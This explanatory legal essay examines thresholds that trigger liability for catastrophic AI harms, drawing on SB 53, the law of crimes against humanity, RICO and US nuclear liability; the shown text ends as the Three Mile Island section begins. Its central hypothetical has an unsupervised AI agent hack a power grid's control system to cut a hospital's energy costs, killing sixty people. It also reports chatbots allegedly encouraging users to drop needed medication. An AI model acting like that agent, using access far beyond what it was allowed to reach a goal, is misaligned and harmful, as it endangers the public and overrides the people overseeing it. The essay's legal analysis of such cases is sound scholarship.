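# Threshold conditions for triggering liability for catastrophic AI harms

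## What a threshold condition does in a liability rule

A threshold condition is a fact, beyond the harmful act itself, that someone must show before a legal rule applies. It concerns scale, pattern, pathway or context. Criminal law, nuclear law and insurance have relied on such conditions for decades. Since 2024, American legislators have been writing them into bills on artificial intelligence, often as a number of deaths or a sum of money. The aim is to apply special duties or liability to catastrophes and leave everyday harm under the general law.

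Imagine an AI agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks on computers by itself, whose job is to cut a hospital group's electricity bill. Nobody supervises it. One winter weekend it breaks into the control system of the regional grid in search of a cheaper supply and brings the power down. The hospitals' neglected backup generators fail too. Sixty people die, and the outage does $400 million of damage to property. (Assume for simplicity that nobody else suffers a serious injury.)

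This case would qualify under a statute with a special rule for AI incidents that kill more than 50 people, but not if the threshold were 100. An alternative threshold of $1 billion in property damage wouldn't change either result, because the outage caused less than half that amount. Thresholds in real drafts have changed by this much. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed an earlier version of SB 53, a 2025 California law on the most powerful AI models, that set the threshold at more than 100 people killed or seriously hurt. The enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, set it at more than 50.

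### What a claimant must prove anyway

Most American claims over accidental harm are for negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. A widow who sues the developer of the hospital agent must prove that the developer owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused damage. Super Lawyers' *Liability and Risk Management* lists much the same elements for lay readers.

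Duty is usually easy to establish when people die. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a company owes reasonable care to everyone whose person or property it foreseeably puts at risk, with or without a contract, so it doesn't matter that the patients never used the model. Breach is harder to prove. The widow must identify a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken and this one didn't. According to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*, courts weigh the foreseeable risks, the severity of the possible harm and the burden of the safeguard. To prove causation, she must show that her husband would have lived but for the breach and that a death of this general kind was foreseeable. The developer's lawyers will contest this by pointing to the generators. Finally, she must show damage, which means a loss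 that the law recognises, such as death or wrecked property.

Under strict liability, the claimant must prove causation and damage but not breach, so the defendant pays for the harm it caused even if it took reasonable care. In the magazine essay *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil, a law professor who favours this approach for advanced AI, gives the examples of a neighbour who blasts with dynamite and one who keeps a tiger. Both owe compensation for the harm they cause, even if they were careful. Courts reserve this treatment for "abnormally dangerous" activities. They consider how large the risk is, how far care can reduce it, how common the activity is and how much good it does, and they rarely add new activities to the category. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI could conceivably qualify, but note that courts typically decline to impose strict liability on a manufacturer once a dangerous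 object has left its possession.

In a criminal case, the state prosecutes, must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, and for serious offences must normally prove a guilty state of mind such as intent or recklessness. The outcome is punishment, which may include prison. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Some underrated reasons why the AI safety community should…*, argues that criminal sanctions without fault would be unreasonable for AI, because a compute provider, developer, deployer and user may all have contributed to the same harm. It adds that malicious users don't raise this difficulty, since prosecutors can prove their intent under existing law.

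A claimant who wins a civil case receives compensatory damages, which cover losses such as lost earnings or the cost of rebuilding a substation. Courts can add punitive damages to punish and deter, but generally only for conduct much worse than carelessness. If the hospital developer overlooked a flaw, the families should expect compensation. If its engineers had reported the flaw three times and an executive shipped the agent anyway, a jury might also award punitive damages.

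None of this involves a minimum number of victims. One death is enough for a negligence suit, and so is a dented car.

### Where the threshold can sit

A legislature that wants to treat the hospital case differently can put its number in several places.

| Place of the threshold | If the case meets it | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| An element of the claim or crime | The families can bring that claim, or the state that charge, if they prove the rest | That claim or charge fails, though others may remain |
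| The definition of who the rule covers | The special rules bind the developer | The developer stands outside them, however many people die |
| A switch from negligence to strict liability | The families need not prove carelessness | They must prove it |
| A shield or a cap | The developer owes nothing, or only up to a ceiling | The developer owes full damages under the ordinary rules |
| A regulatory duty to report or stop | The developer must notify an agency or halt the model | No such duty arises |

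Criminal lawyers call a threshold that forms part of the offence a contextual element. Wherever the threshold appears, the more important distinction is between a trigger, which makes a defendant easier to hold liable once the facts cross it, and a shield, which protects a defendant that would otherwise be liable. Each side's interests depend on which kind it is. If the trigger is 50 deaths, the developer has reason to argue that 11 of the 60 patients would have died that weekend anyway, which would lower the count to 49. The families would want that lower count if the threshold were a shield instead.

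Liability shields can also depend on conduct instead of scale, for example by granting immunity to developers that follow an approved standard. Van der Merwe and colleagues are wary even of this version, because an immune company has less reason to do more than the standard requires, and AI safety practices are too immature to lock in.

A coverage threshold limits which defendants a liability rule applies to, however severe the harm. AI bills tend to impose duties only on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Legislators usually define these developers by computing power, cost or revenue. If a small firm's less capable model brought down a power grid, the firm would fall outside such a bill, and only ordinary negligence law would govern its case.

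A threshold for a safety duty is different from a threshold for being sued, though readers of AI bills often confuse them. SB 53, which uses a number of deaths in defining "catastrophic risk", requires large developers to publish how they manage that risk and frontier developers generally to report "critical safety incidents" to a state office. The state enforces these duties through civil penalties. The item-by-item account of the final bill in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) includes no claim for damages by the injured. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complains in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions to detect violations. The hospital families could sue in negligence whether sixty people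 died or six, regardless of what SB 53 counts as catastrophic.

However, the two systems can affect each other. When a company breaks a safety statute and causes the kind of harm the statute was meant to prevent, courts often treat the violation as strong evidence of negligence. A threshold in a reporting law can therefore help a claimant indirectly, by creating a duty that the developer then breaches. Compliance indirectly helps the developer, but by default only as evidence of reasonable care.

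### What the threshold is made of

The obvious variable in a threshold is the scale of harm, and setting it requires deciding which harms count. A statute can count only deaths, or serious injuries as well. It can require either a number of deaths or a dollar amount of damage, which widens the rule, or require both, which narrows it sharply. It can also exclude whole kinds of loss. Suppose the hospital group's shares fell by $700 million after the outage. Added to the $400 million of physical damage, that loss would exceed a $1 billion threshold, but the final version of SB 53 excludes losses in the value of equity.

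The pathway is how the harm came about. SB 53 lists a few: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a model acting without meaningful human supervision to carry out a cyberattack, or to do something that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it; and a model escaping the control of its developer or user. The hospital agent's unsupervised attack on the grid fits the second description. If the agent had instead miscalculated the order for generator fuel, and the same sixty patients had died in an ordinary storm, none of these descriptions would fit.

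Pattern conditions require the harmful act to be part of something larger, such as a campaign or a repeated practice. A dozen small, connected harms can meet such a condition, while an isolated severe event may not.

The aggregation rule determines which harms a claimant or regulator may add together. SB 53 requires a "single incident", while other rules could combine twelve months of harm from the same model. What counts as a single incident can be unclear. If the outage moved through three towns over three days and killed twenty people in each, a defendant could argue that there were three incidents.

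Someone must also decide, at a particular time, whether the facts meet the threshold. In a damages suit, a judge or jury normally decides this years after the harm. A statute can instead give the decision to an official, or leave much of it to the developer before anything has gone wrong. SB 53 takes roughly the latter approach to risk assessment by requiring large developers to describe their own thresholds for judging whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Timing also matters while harm is still unfolding. If a reporting duty begins at the fifty-first death, a company does not yet have to report an incident that has killed 48 people and left a dozen in intensive care.

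A threshold of actual harm that switches the liability standard also creates uncertainty for developers. They choose their precautions before any harm occurs, so they can't know at the time whether negligence or strict liability will apply. A threshold of foreseeable risk avoids that problem but may create another. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warns that the prospect of liability already discourages developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their own models. If a legal duty depends on what a developer's assessments find, the developer presumably has even more reason not to investigate thoroughly.

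### Overreach and gaps

A liability rule overreaches when it catches ordinary or blameless conduct. In Ramakrishnan's example against the most general form of strict liability, a model teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to break into a crypto wallet and steal the contents. If developers had to pay for every harm they enabled, this developer would have to pay because its model taught well.

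The example rests on an argument about incentives. A developer that must bear all the costs of a general-purpose model but can't charge for all its benefits will hold back useful functions. One reply is that a business unable to cover the harm it does ought to leave the market. Ramakrishnan answers that liability also affects which markets a developer enters and what it lets its models do there. A medical chatbot will sometimes contribute to a death by suggesting a plausible but mistaken diagnosis. If the developer pays each time regardless of fault, fewer people may get a chatbot that helps with diagnosis at all. Hyperdimensional's newsletter essay *How Should AI Liability Work* raises the fear that tort liability could bring the software industry's dynamism to a halt. That is a large claim, but it explains why some people want any new rule to apply only above a high threshold.

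A gap is the opposite failure, in which the rule leaves out serious harm. Suppose that a chatbot, over two years, persuades sixty people in sixty cities to give up medication they need. The death toll equals that of the hospital outage, but under a single-incident rule each death counts separately, so the total never rises above one. Families are already bringing similar cases individually. Business Standard's *When AI chatbots become advisors, who is responsible when things go wrong?* describes a suit filed in October 2026 by the parents of Bowen Wan, who allege that ChatGPT encouraged their daughter to reduce her epilepsy medication before she died. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has responded that the case involved an older version of the model.

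A threshold based only on the death toll can overreach and leave gaps at the same time, so raising or lowering it doesn't simply trade one problem for the other. This is because bigger disasters often don't involve worse conduct. Sixty people may die despite a company's excellent precautions, while a reckless developer has only a near miss, an event that could easily have caused a catastrophe but didn't. The rule can then make the careful company strictly liable and never reach the reckless one.

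How much a gap matters also depends on which rule applies when the threshold isn't met. If the hospital case doesn't trigger strict liability, the families can still sue for negligence, which may serve them well enough.

### How unsettled the general law is

That fallback exists for AI developers, but it is uncertain. Ramakrishnan considers ordinary negligence the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to them today. It protects people well against physical injury but poorly against purely financial or emotional loss. If the agent had drained $400 million from patients' bank accounts instead of cutting the power, the developer might have owed the victims no duty of care.

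Claimants would often prefer to sue under products liability, which in some respects doesn't require proof of fault. But it applies only to products, and courts have typically treated software as a service, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) points out. The best-known ruling the other way is Garcia v. Character Technologies, in which a mother sued over her teenage son's suicide after his long involvement with a chatbot. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida let her product claims proceed. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* calls the decision a game-changer, but Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* maintains that it left the product question open. The passage that McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) quote supports a reading between these two, since the judge treated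 the chatbot as a product only to the extent that the claims arose from defects in its design. The parties settled before any court reached the merits, and no state court has clearly resolved the question.

*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (Axios, August 2026) counted a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to deaths, mental distress or public danger. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. OpenAI is contesting the basic elements of the claims in suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October it added that ChatGPT can't count as a product, let alone a defective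 one (Field 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). States may well split on liability for misuse by third parties, as they have over gun makers.

Claimants may also struggle to prove their case. Tran (2026) argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that opaque models and long supply chains systematically disadvantage claimants, who can't see inside the system that hurt them. Anat Lior, another law professor whom Axios interviewed, is less pessimistic and says that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that fact alone. Ramakrishnan would have courts adopt a version of this rule for AI generally. A claimant could then reach the jury without further evidence of carelessness by showing that a model plainly malfunctioned, which would surely include an agent attacking a power grid to save on electricity.

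Very large harms pose a particular problem for liability even when no statute sets a threshold. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that judges sometimes find ways to limit liability they regard as enormous or indeterminate. A company also cannot pay more than it has, so damages beyond its means give it no additional reason to take care.

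## 1945 to today: crimes that require a widespread or systematic attack

Criminal law can imprison a defendant however little money he has, and it contains one of the oldest thresholds for mass harm. A man who shoots his neighbour in a quarrel commits murder, and the local police deal with him. If the shooting happens during a campaign to drive an ethnic group out of the district, it may also be a crime against humanity. The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague might try him for that, as might the courts of some countries he has never visited.

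Chaitidou (2014), a legal officer at the International Criminal Court, explains in *The ICC Case Law on the Contextual Elements of Crimes Against Humanity* that murder and rape aren't international crimes in themselves. The surrounding context makes them international, and on one view it also gives the Court its jurisdiction. States guard their right to try murders committed on their own territory. The usual justification for letting outsiders try them is that the local authorities may be behind the killings or unable to stop them.

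A defendant can be liable for a small act if it was part of a widespread or systematic attack. After the Second World War, German courts convicted people who had denounced a single acquaintance to the Gestapo, because each denunciation contributed to a much larger persecution. SB 53's death threshold, by contrast, applies to a single incident.

### From a link with war to an attack on civilians

The Allied governments wrote the first definition of crimes against humanity in August 1945, for the Nuremberg trial of German leaders. It covered murder, enslavement, deportation and persecution of civilians, before or during the war. These acts counted only if they were connected to another crime that the tribunal could try, which in practice meant aggressive war or war crimes. A semicolon in the text left room to argue that this condition applied only to persecution, so the Allies replaced it with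 a comma in October. Robert Jackson, the chief American prosecutor, had explained the condition to the other delegations. He acknowledged that minorities in the United States were sometimes treated unfairly too, and argued that outsiders could punish Germany's treatment of its own citizens only because it was part of a plan for an unjust war.

The required link to war protected the victors from their own precedent, and it left a large gap in the law. The Nuremberg judges found the persecution of German Jews before 1939 revolting and horrible, but they declined to treat it generally as a crime against humanity because the prosecutors hadn't proved that link.

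Drafters later removed that link in stages, usually replacing it with another condition. The law professor Robinson compares the results in *The Draft Convention on Crimes Against Humanity* (2014). The statute of the Yugoslavia tribunal (1993) requires an armed conflict. The Rwanda tribunal's statute (1994) drops that requirement but adds a discriminatory motive. The Rome Statute (1998), the ICC's founding treaty, requires neither, but it does require a "State or organizational policy". According to Chaitidou, the ICC has never tried to reintroduce the two older conditions through interpretation.

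### What a prosecutor must prove under Article 7

Article 7 of the Rome Statute lists the acts that can qualify as crimes against humanity, including murder, extermination, torture, rape and persecution. The prosecutor must prove one of these acts and connect it to a "widespread or systematic attack directed against any civilian population". The attack need not be military. It is a course of conduct in which people commit the listed acts multiple times, so an isolated killing, however cruel, does not qualify if it has no link to such an attack.

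"Widespread" refers to scale, above all the number of victims. "Systematic" refers to organization, and judges look for acts too regular to be a coincidence. Neither term has a numerical threshold, so it is unclear whether fifty deaths are enough. An attack has to meet only one of the two conditions. Some governments at the Rome conference wanted to require both, which would have excluded large but chaotic killings as well as small, methodical campaigns. In a later United Nations debate on a new treaty, one delegate stressed that the requirement was "disjunctive".

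The compromise at Rome kept the "or" between "widespread" and "systematic" but limited its effect through the definition of "attack". The acts must follow or further a policy of a state or an organization to commit such an attack. If unconnected criminals murder 5,000 people in a country in a year, the killing is widespread, but Article 7 doesn't apply because nobody has a policy of attacking civilians. A systematic campaign must likewise include multiple acts.

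How much the policy requirement narrows the crime depends on what counts as a policy. Robinson thinks the requirement should screen out ordinary crime early and do little more. In his view, a policy exists if a state or organization encouraged the attack, even without a written plan or approval from the top, and judges can infer one when coincidence is implausible. The *Elements of Crimes*, a supplement that guides the Court's judges, is somewhat stricter and requires the state or organization to "actively promote or encourage" the attack. A footnote accepts deliberate inaction in exceptional cases, if it is consciously aimed at encouraging the attack. A government's failure to act doesn't prove a policy by itself.

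Other lawyers would abolish the requirement. In the Kunarac case (2002), the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals judges said that nothing in customary international law supported it. Robinson replies that they did so in a thinly reasoned footnote, citing authorities that either did not address the point or contradicted it. He leans towards keeping the requirement but concedes that the precedents are too sparse and inconsistent to settle the matter.

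Finally, the accused must act "with knowledge of the attack". A guard who tortures a prisoner must know that his conduct is part of an attack on civilians, or intend it to be. He needn't know the details of the plan. This requirement is separate from the state of mind required for the underlying act, which is normally intent and knowledge under Article 30 of the Statute.

### Kenya and the meaning of "organization"

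For some years the ICC had little trouble with these elements, because its first cases concerned armies and rebel movements. In November 2009, the prosecutor Luis Moreno Ocampo asked to investigate the violence that had killed more than 1,100 people after Kenya's disputed 2007 presidential election. Chaitidou describes attacks by ordinary civilians seen as supporters of political parties, in different places and with varying intensity, over about two months. This raised the question of whose policy, if any, the attacks followed.

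In March 2010, a majority of the judges held that a group could count as an organization if it was capable of acts that infringe basic human values. They would consider factors such as its command structure, means and control of territory, but treated none as essential. Judge Hans-Peter Kaul dissented, arguing that an organization had to resemble a state, with a lasting structure, a hierarchy and the power to impose its policy on its members. This test would normally exclude mobs and criminal gangs.

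Kaul worried that if any sufficiently dangerous group qualified, an international court could take over organized crime cases that belonged in national courts. The majority in effect answered that a narrower test would leave a gap, since a village that loses its people to an informal network suffers no less than one attacked by a government ministry. Kaul's fear seems overstated, because even under the majority's test a drug gang would qualify only if it directed an attack at a civilian population and committed the listed acts as part of it. Robinson also leans toward the broader test and sees the Court's case law converging on it, though he wouldn't fix any definition permanently.

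The Kenya cases never settled the question. The prosecution withdrew its case against Uhuru Kenyatta in 2014, and in 2016 the judges ended the case against William Ruto and Joshua Sang for lack of evidence, amid allegations of interference with witnesses. But the dispute influenced other cases, where Chaitidou reports that some chambers began to examine each contextual element more strictly. In the case of Callixte Mbarushimana, a leader of a Rwandan rebel group in Congo, one chamber refused to confirm charges of crimes against humanity because it saw no evidence of a policy. Another left such crimes out of the arrest warrant for the group's commander, Sylvestre Mudacumura, for the same reason. Judges also asked for more evidence of a policy before sending Laurent Gbagbo, the former president of Côte d'Ivoire, to trial. The trial judges acquitted him in 2019, partly because the prosecution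 had still not shown one.

### The new treaty

Article 7 binds the ICC, but no global treaty yet obliges states to prevent and punish crimes against humanity in their own courts. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, began drafting one in 2014. In *First report on crimes against humanity* (Murphy, 2015), its rapporteur copied the Rome definition because most states already accepted it, making three changes that he called non-substantive. Robinson had given another reason to keep the definition, that new negotiations might well produce a narrower one. According to *Introduction to the Work of the ABILA Study Group* (Sadat, 2026), the Commission deleted the definition of gender but never considered the merits of other proposals to change the definition of the crimes.

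Governments can now reopen the definition of crimes against humanity. *Widening the Crime, Narrowing the Machinery* (Raman, 2026) counts sixty-two states and other entities that filed amendments to the Commission's 2019 draft. The definition drew more amendments than any other provision, and nearly all of them would add prohibited acts such as forced marriage, the slave trade or starvation. The amendments mostly left the threshold alone. A joint filing led by Sierra Leone, for example, repeats the opening words of Article 7 unchanged.

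Russia is an exception. Its filing appears to require that the acts themselves be widespread or systematic, whereas Article 7 requires only that they be part of such an attack. The filing also moves the policy requirement into the opening sentence and seems to delete the words about knowledge of the attack. The first change could exclude the informer who denounces one neighbour, since a single denunciation is neither widespread nor systematic, but the deletion would give prosecutors less to prove.

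Raman attributes the other governments' willingness to add acts to the treaty's lack of a court, which means each new act only expands what a state's own prosecutors can charge. Proposals for a body to monitor states were rare. Negotiators meet again in April 2027, and Human Rights Watch expects the main conference in 2028 and 2029, with adoption possible in 2029. Countries that want a lower threshold needn't wait, because the draft lets them adopt a broader definition in national law.

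### The American racketeering test

American law also makes a pattern of crimes a trigger for liability, in civil suits as well as prosecutions. The Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act of 1970 (RICO) targets people who run an enterprise through a "pattern of racketeering activity", which requires at least two crimes from a statutory list, normally within ten years of each other. A private claimant who proves the pattern and the resulting loss recovers triple damages.

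The Supreme Court explained what a pattern is in H.J. Inc. v. Northwestern Bell (1989). Customers of a telephone company alleged that it had bribed members of Minnesota's utilities commission over several years to approve excessive rates. The lower courts dismissed the case because all the bribes served a single scheme. The Supreme Court revived it, requiring instead that the crimes be related and continuous. Crimes can be related by similar purposes, participants, victims or methods, for example. They are continuous if they extended over a substantial period or threatened to continue. A few weeks or months of crime with no threat of more would not be enough. Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the result but thought this guidance was of little help.

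The requirement that the crimes be related partly overlaps with "systematic" in Article 7, but Article 7 has no real equivalent of continuity. In 2024 a court in Guinea convicted the country's former military ruler of crimes against humanity over a massacre that began in a stadium in September 2009 and largely ended within days.

The racketeering test would therefore classify the earlier AI examples differently from SB 53. The hospital agent's attack on the grid lasted one weekend, so it would not meet the continuity requirement unless the agent was likely to do it again. The chatbot that persuaded sixty people to stop taking their medication over two years would probably satisfy both parts of the test, which would at least let a court consider the sixty deaths together. The families would still lose, because careless medical advice isn't on the list of racketeering crimes and the statute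 compensates injury to business or property, not death itself.

### Two AI cases under Article 7

*Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (Coco, 2026) describes a hypothetical intelligence officer who oversees a system that flags people by ethnicity and religion. We can imagine a simpler and worse case in which an interior ministry official has a model search phone records and donations for members of a religious minority. He approves the resulting list of 9,000 names, knowing that the police will detain everyone on it without charge, and they do so over two months.

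Suppose an AI developer's safety team tells the chief executive that a new model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, and puts the chance of a mass-casualty attack at one in twenty. She releases the model anyway. Eight months later, four people with a shared grudge use it to make the pathogen, and 4,000 people die.

| Element | The official | The chief executive |
|---|---|---|
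| A listed act | Imprisonment and persecution | Murder, but the four users commit it |
| An attack on civilians | The detentions | The killings perhaps, but not the release of the model |
| Widespread or systematic | Both | Widespread, if the killings count as an attack |
| Policy | The government's | The company has none to attack anyone |
| Knowledge and intent | He knows the plan and wants it to succeed | She foresees a risk |

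The official's use of AI barely affects his guilt. Coco finds that most scholars treat AI as a tool and hold the human behind it responsible. Using the model may even help the prosecution, since a written instruction to select people by religion is good evidence of a policy.

Coco's own version of the case is harder. His officer recognizes that the system is biased and open to misuse, justifies it on national security grounds, and only later sees the government use it for mass arrests. The Court has generally required a high degree of certainty about the criminal outcome, and under the Rome Statute an ordinary accomplice must act for the purpose of facilitating the crime. The officer's conviction could depend on what he knew while he was running the system.

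The case against the chief executive fails much earlier, because releasing a product, even a dangerous one, isn't an attack on a civilian population. A prosecutor would have to treat the poisoning as the attack and her as an accomplice to it.

The policy requirement is also a problem. Four people are hardly an organization in Kaul's sense. The answer is less clear under the Kenya majority's test, which depends on what a group is capable of, because the model has made these four capable of killing thousands. If AI keeps lowering the number of people needed for an atrocity, the Kenya dispute will matter a good deal more than it did in 2010. But even if the four counted as an organization, the policy would be theirs, not the company's. The company's policy was to sell a model, and ignoring a safety report isn't inaction consciously aimed at encouraging an attack.

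The case against her fails most clearly on her state of mind. Article 30 requires that she meant to cause the deaths or knew they would follow in the ordinary course of events, and a one-in-twenty chance falls far short of that. Knowingly taking an unjustified risk is recklessness, which Coco says is generally not enough under the Statute. Negligence is generally not enough either. She also couldn't have known of an attack that nobody had yet planned. The Statute does hold a civilian superior responsible for consciously disregarding clear information about crimes, but only crimes committed by subordinates under her control, and customers aren't subordinates.

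Charging the company instead wouldn't solve this. The ICC can try only individuals. The draft treaty does provide for the liability of legal persons, and *Towards a Convention on Crimes against Humanity*, from the Berlin legal organization ECCHR, supports that provision. But a prosecutor would still have to prove the attack, the policy and the knowledge, unless a legislature created a new corporate offence for AI harm. Without one, the remaining options are manslaughter and negligence under national law, and how those apply to AI is uncertain.

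Coco discusses lowering the mental threshold to negligence or even strict liability. He reports the scholar Christine Carpenter's suggestion that strict liability could apply to "ultrahazardous" AI-enabled attacks. She would identify these by much the same factors that American courts use in civil cases over dynamite and tigers. Using those factors to convict people of atrocities would be a far larger step, and Coco calls it a significant departure. Strict liability also wouldn't help convict the chief executive unless the attack and policy requirements were dropped too.

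### Proposals for AI

The ICC's prosecutors have been more conservative. On 3 December 2025 they issued a policy on cyber-enabled crimes. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) says this policy affirms that the Rome Statute applies fully to conduct in cyberspace. The policy doesn't expand the Court's jurisdiction, according to CADE's *International Criminal Court issues policy clarifying treatment of cyber-enabled crimes*.

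The ICC Bar Association, which represents lawyers who practise before the Court, had commented on the draft in its *Position Paper* (2025). Its AI working group objected to passages suggesting that cyber-enabled acts could be prosecuted only as part of larger criminal campaigns. It wanted the prosecutors to affirm that AI-facilitated acts, such as persecution by algorithm, "may independently satisfy Rome Statute thresholds". For crimes against humanity, that is right if it means that a campaign run largely through AI can itself be the attack. An isolated act would still not be enough, because a policy paper can't remove the attack requirement from Article 7.

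The group also asked how the "ordinary course of events" applies to AI tools that behave as their designers intended but not always predictably. The answer could matter to developers because, if a model helps with a weapon in one test out of twenty, it may be close to certain that someone among millions of users will succeed in misusing it, even though any particular user is unlikely to.

These proposals all interpret existing crimes. No proposal turned up for a separate AI offence or liability rule that would require a widespread or systematic attack, although one may exist.

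### Postericide

The political theorist Catriona McKinnon would drop the attack and policy requirements. *Endangering Humanity* (2017) proposes a new international crime, "postericide", which a person would commit by intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the extinction or near extinction of humanity. The offence would punish creating the danger, even if nobody has died, because there might be no court left after the harm occurs. McKinnon has applied the idea mainly to climate change, but a reckless AI release could fit the same definition.

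McKinnon's proposed crime would apply only in extreme cases, though. Its mental threshold is lower than Article 7's, but its threshold of scale is far higher. The chief executive was reckless enough to meet the mental threshold, but she might not be guilty, because a model that enables the deaths of 4,000 people isn't necessarily fit to bring humanity near extinction. A developer whose model nearly set off a global pandemic could be guilty even if nobody fell ill.

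One objection is that recklessness is too low a standard for such a grave crime. Coco notes that the mental threshold in international criminal law is deliberately high, partly because the label is so severe. McKinnon's supporters can reply that national laws already punish reckless endangerment on the roads, where far less is at stake.

Proof is the harder problem, because prosecutors would have to show beyond reasonable doubt that the conduct was fit to cause human extinction, which has never happened. Experts also disagree enormously about how likely AI is to cause it. A developer who sincerely thought the danger negligible wouldn't be reckless, which again rewards companies for not examining the risk closely. Responsibility may be easier to assign for AI than for climate change, because hardly any single emitter endangers humanity alone, while investigators can trace an AI release to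 one company and a few decisions.

A prosecutor could also overreach and threaten scientists whose work is frightening but useful. Even if enough governments agreed to add the crime to the Rome Statute, the amendment would bind only the member states that accepted it. The United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, have never joined the Court.

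## 1966 to 2000: the nuclear threshold that Three Mile Island did not meet

American nuclear law sets a numerical threshold, whereas Article 7 doesn't specify how many victims make an attack widespread. Crossing the nuclear threshold changes the rules of a civil suit rather than leading to criminal punishment. The Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the most serious at a licensed American reactor up to then, tested that threshold.

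### A cap for the operators

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 governs who pays when a nuclear plant harms the public. Congress passed it because power companies were unwilling to build plants without it. *Promise, Peril, and Procedure* (Dobbins 2019) recounts that insurers offered about $60 million of cover per plant, while estimates of the damage from a disaster were ten or a hundred times as much. Congress capped the operator's liability at $60 million and added up to $500 million of government money. Beyond that, victims would get nothing unless Congress voted more. The $560 million total had little scientific basis. A government study in 1957 put the worst case at $7 billion in property damage, and Senator Clinton Anderson, one of the Act's sponsors, conceded that he had wanted a figure that wouldn't frighten the country or Congress to death.

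The cap limits liability for every nuclear incident, large or small. Congress has since raised it and moved the cost from the government to the industry. Each operator buys as much private insurance as the market offers at a reasonable price, and if the damage exceeds that, every licensed power plant contributes to a common pool. Together, the insurance and the pool provided about $13.8 billion per accident in 2018. Dobbins cites cost estimates of nearly $500 billion each for Chernobyl and Fukushima. Residents can't claim on their own policies, because American property and liability insurance excludes nuclear accidents (Congressional Research Service, 2025). In 2024, Congress extended the scheme again and Cristian Trout proposed adapting it for AI.

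### A trigger for the victims

Under the 1957 Act, victims still had to sue under state law, and by 1966 Congress had begun to worry about how their claims would fare after a major accident. Some states might require them to prove negligence. In some, the time limit for suing could run out before a victim knew of an injury, such as a cancer that takes years to appear. The idea of a federal right to sue met considerable resistance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 1979), which licenses reactors, described the resulting compromise in a background paper on Three Mile Island. The regulator would require operators and insurers to waive certain defences in their insurance and indemnity contracts, which amounted to strict liability by contract.

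The insurers objected that they would face "nuisance suits" over trivial leaks. They argued that ordinary state law could handle minor accidents, which didn't require quick, massive payments. As a compromise, U.S. Congress' *Pub. Law 89-645* (1966) removes these defences only in an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". The insurers had wanted this threshold to be hard to meet.

Once the NRC declares such an occurrence, a defendant can no longer argue that it took reasonable care, that the claimant was careless or accepted the risk, or that it enjoys governmental or charitable immunity. It also can't object that a suit is late if the claimant sued within three years of learning of the injury and its cause. In 1979, this rule covered only suits filed within twenty years of the accident. The claimant must still prove the injury, the amount of the loss and the causal link to the accident.

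The causal link is the hardest of these to prove in cancer cases. If a release raises residents' risk of a certain cancer from 10 to 12 percent, it causes one in six of the cases that follow, but no patient can show that it more likely than not caused hers. A declaration by the NRC does not make this easier to prove. O'Connell (2014), in *Causation's Nuclear Future*, would make the defendant pay in proportion to the added risk, which here is a sixth of each patient's loss.

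### Two criteria, both required

In 1968, the NRC's predecessor set two numerical criteria for an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence." They still applied in August 2026, according to the eCFR's *Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrences*, the government's online text of the regulation. An accident must meet both criteria, but it can meet each one by satisfying any of the alternatives listed under it.

| Criterion | Alternatives |
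|---|---|
| I. Substantial radiation offsite | Someone offsite received, or could have received, more than 20 rem to the whole body or bone marrow, 30 rem to the thyroid or another organ, or 60 rem to the skin |
| | At least 100 square metres of offsite property have contamination above set levels |
| II. Substantial damage offsite | Five or more people die or enter hospital within 30 days, with clinical evidence of injury from the nuclear material |
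| | One person suffers at least $2.5 million of damage, or everyone together at least $5 million |
| | At least 50 people each suffer $5,000 or more of damage, and the total is at least $1 million |

A rem is a unit of radiation dose, and the rules allow a nuclear worker about 5 rem a year. "Offsite" means beyond the plant's grounds, so the loss of the reactor itself doesn't count. Damage includes the cost of cleaning property, the loss of its use, and the cost of appropriate precautions such as evacuation.

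The drafters set the doses far above ordinary safety limits to catch only exceptional events, and stressed that these doses were not the point at which radiation begins to injure people. But they also thought the levels were low enough that an accident was "extremely unlikely" to meet the damage criterion without exceeding them. If that were right, the first criterion would work as a quick screening test, and requiring both would put victims at almost no disadvantage.

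Nobody has adjusted the dollar amounts since 1968, although the liability cap, which protects the operators, does rise with inflation. Inflation has since cut the value of $5 million by roughly nine-tenths, so the damage criterion has become much easier to meet.

The NRC can open an inquiry itself, or the operator or anyone affected can petition for one. If the agency won't have enough information within seven days of hearing about the event, it publishes a notice asking for evidence. If it makes no declaration within 90 days of that notice, the event counts as not extraordinary, unless the agency extends the deadline. Delay therefore favours the defendants. The statute bars courts from reviewing the decision, whichever way it goes.

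### The 1980 determination

On 28 March 1979, a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. The governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave, and many other people left too.

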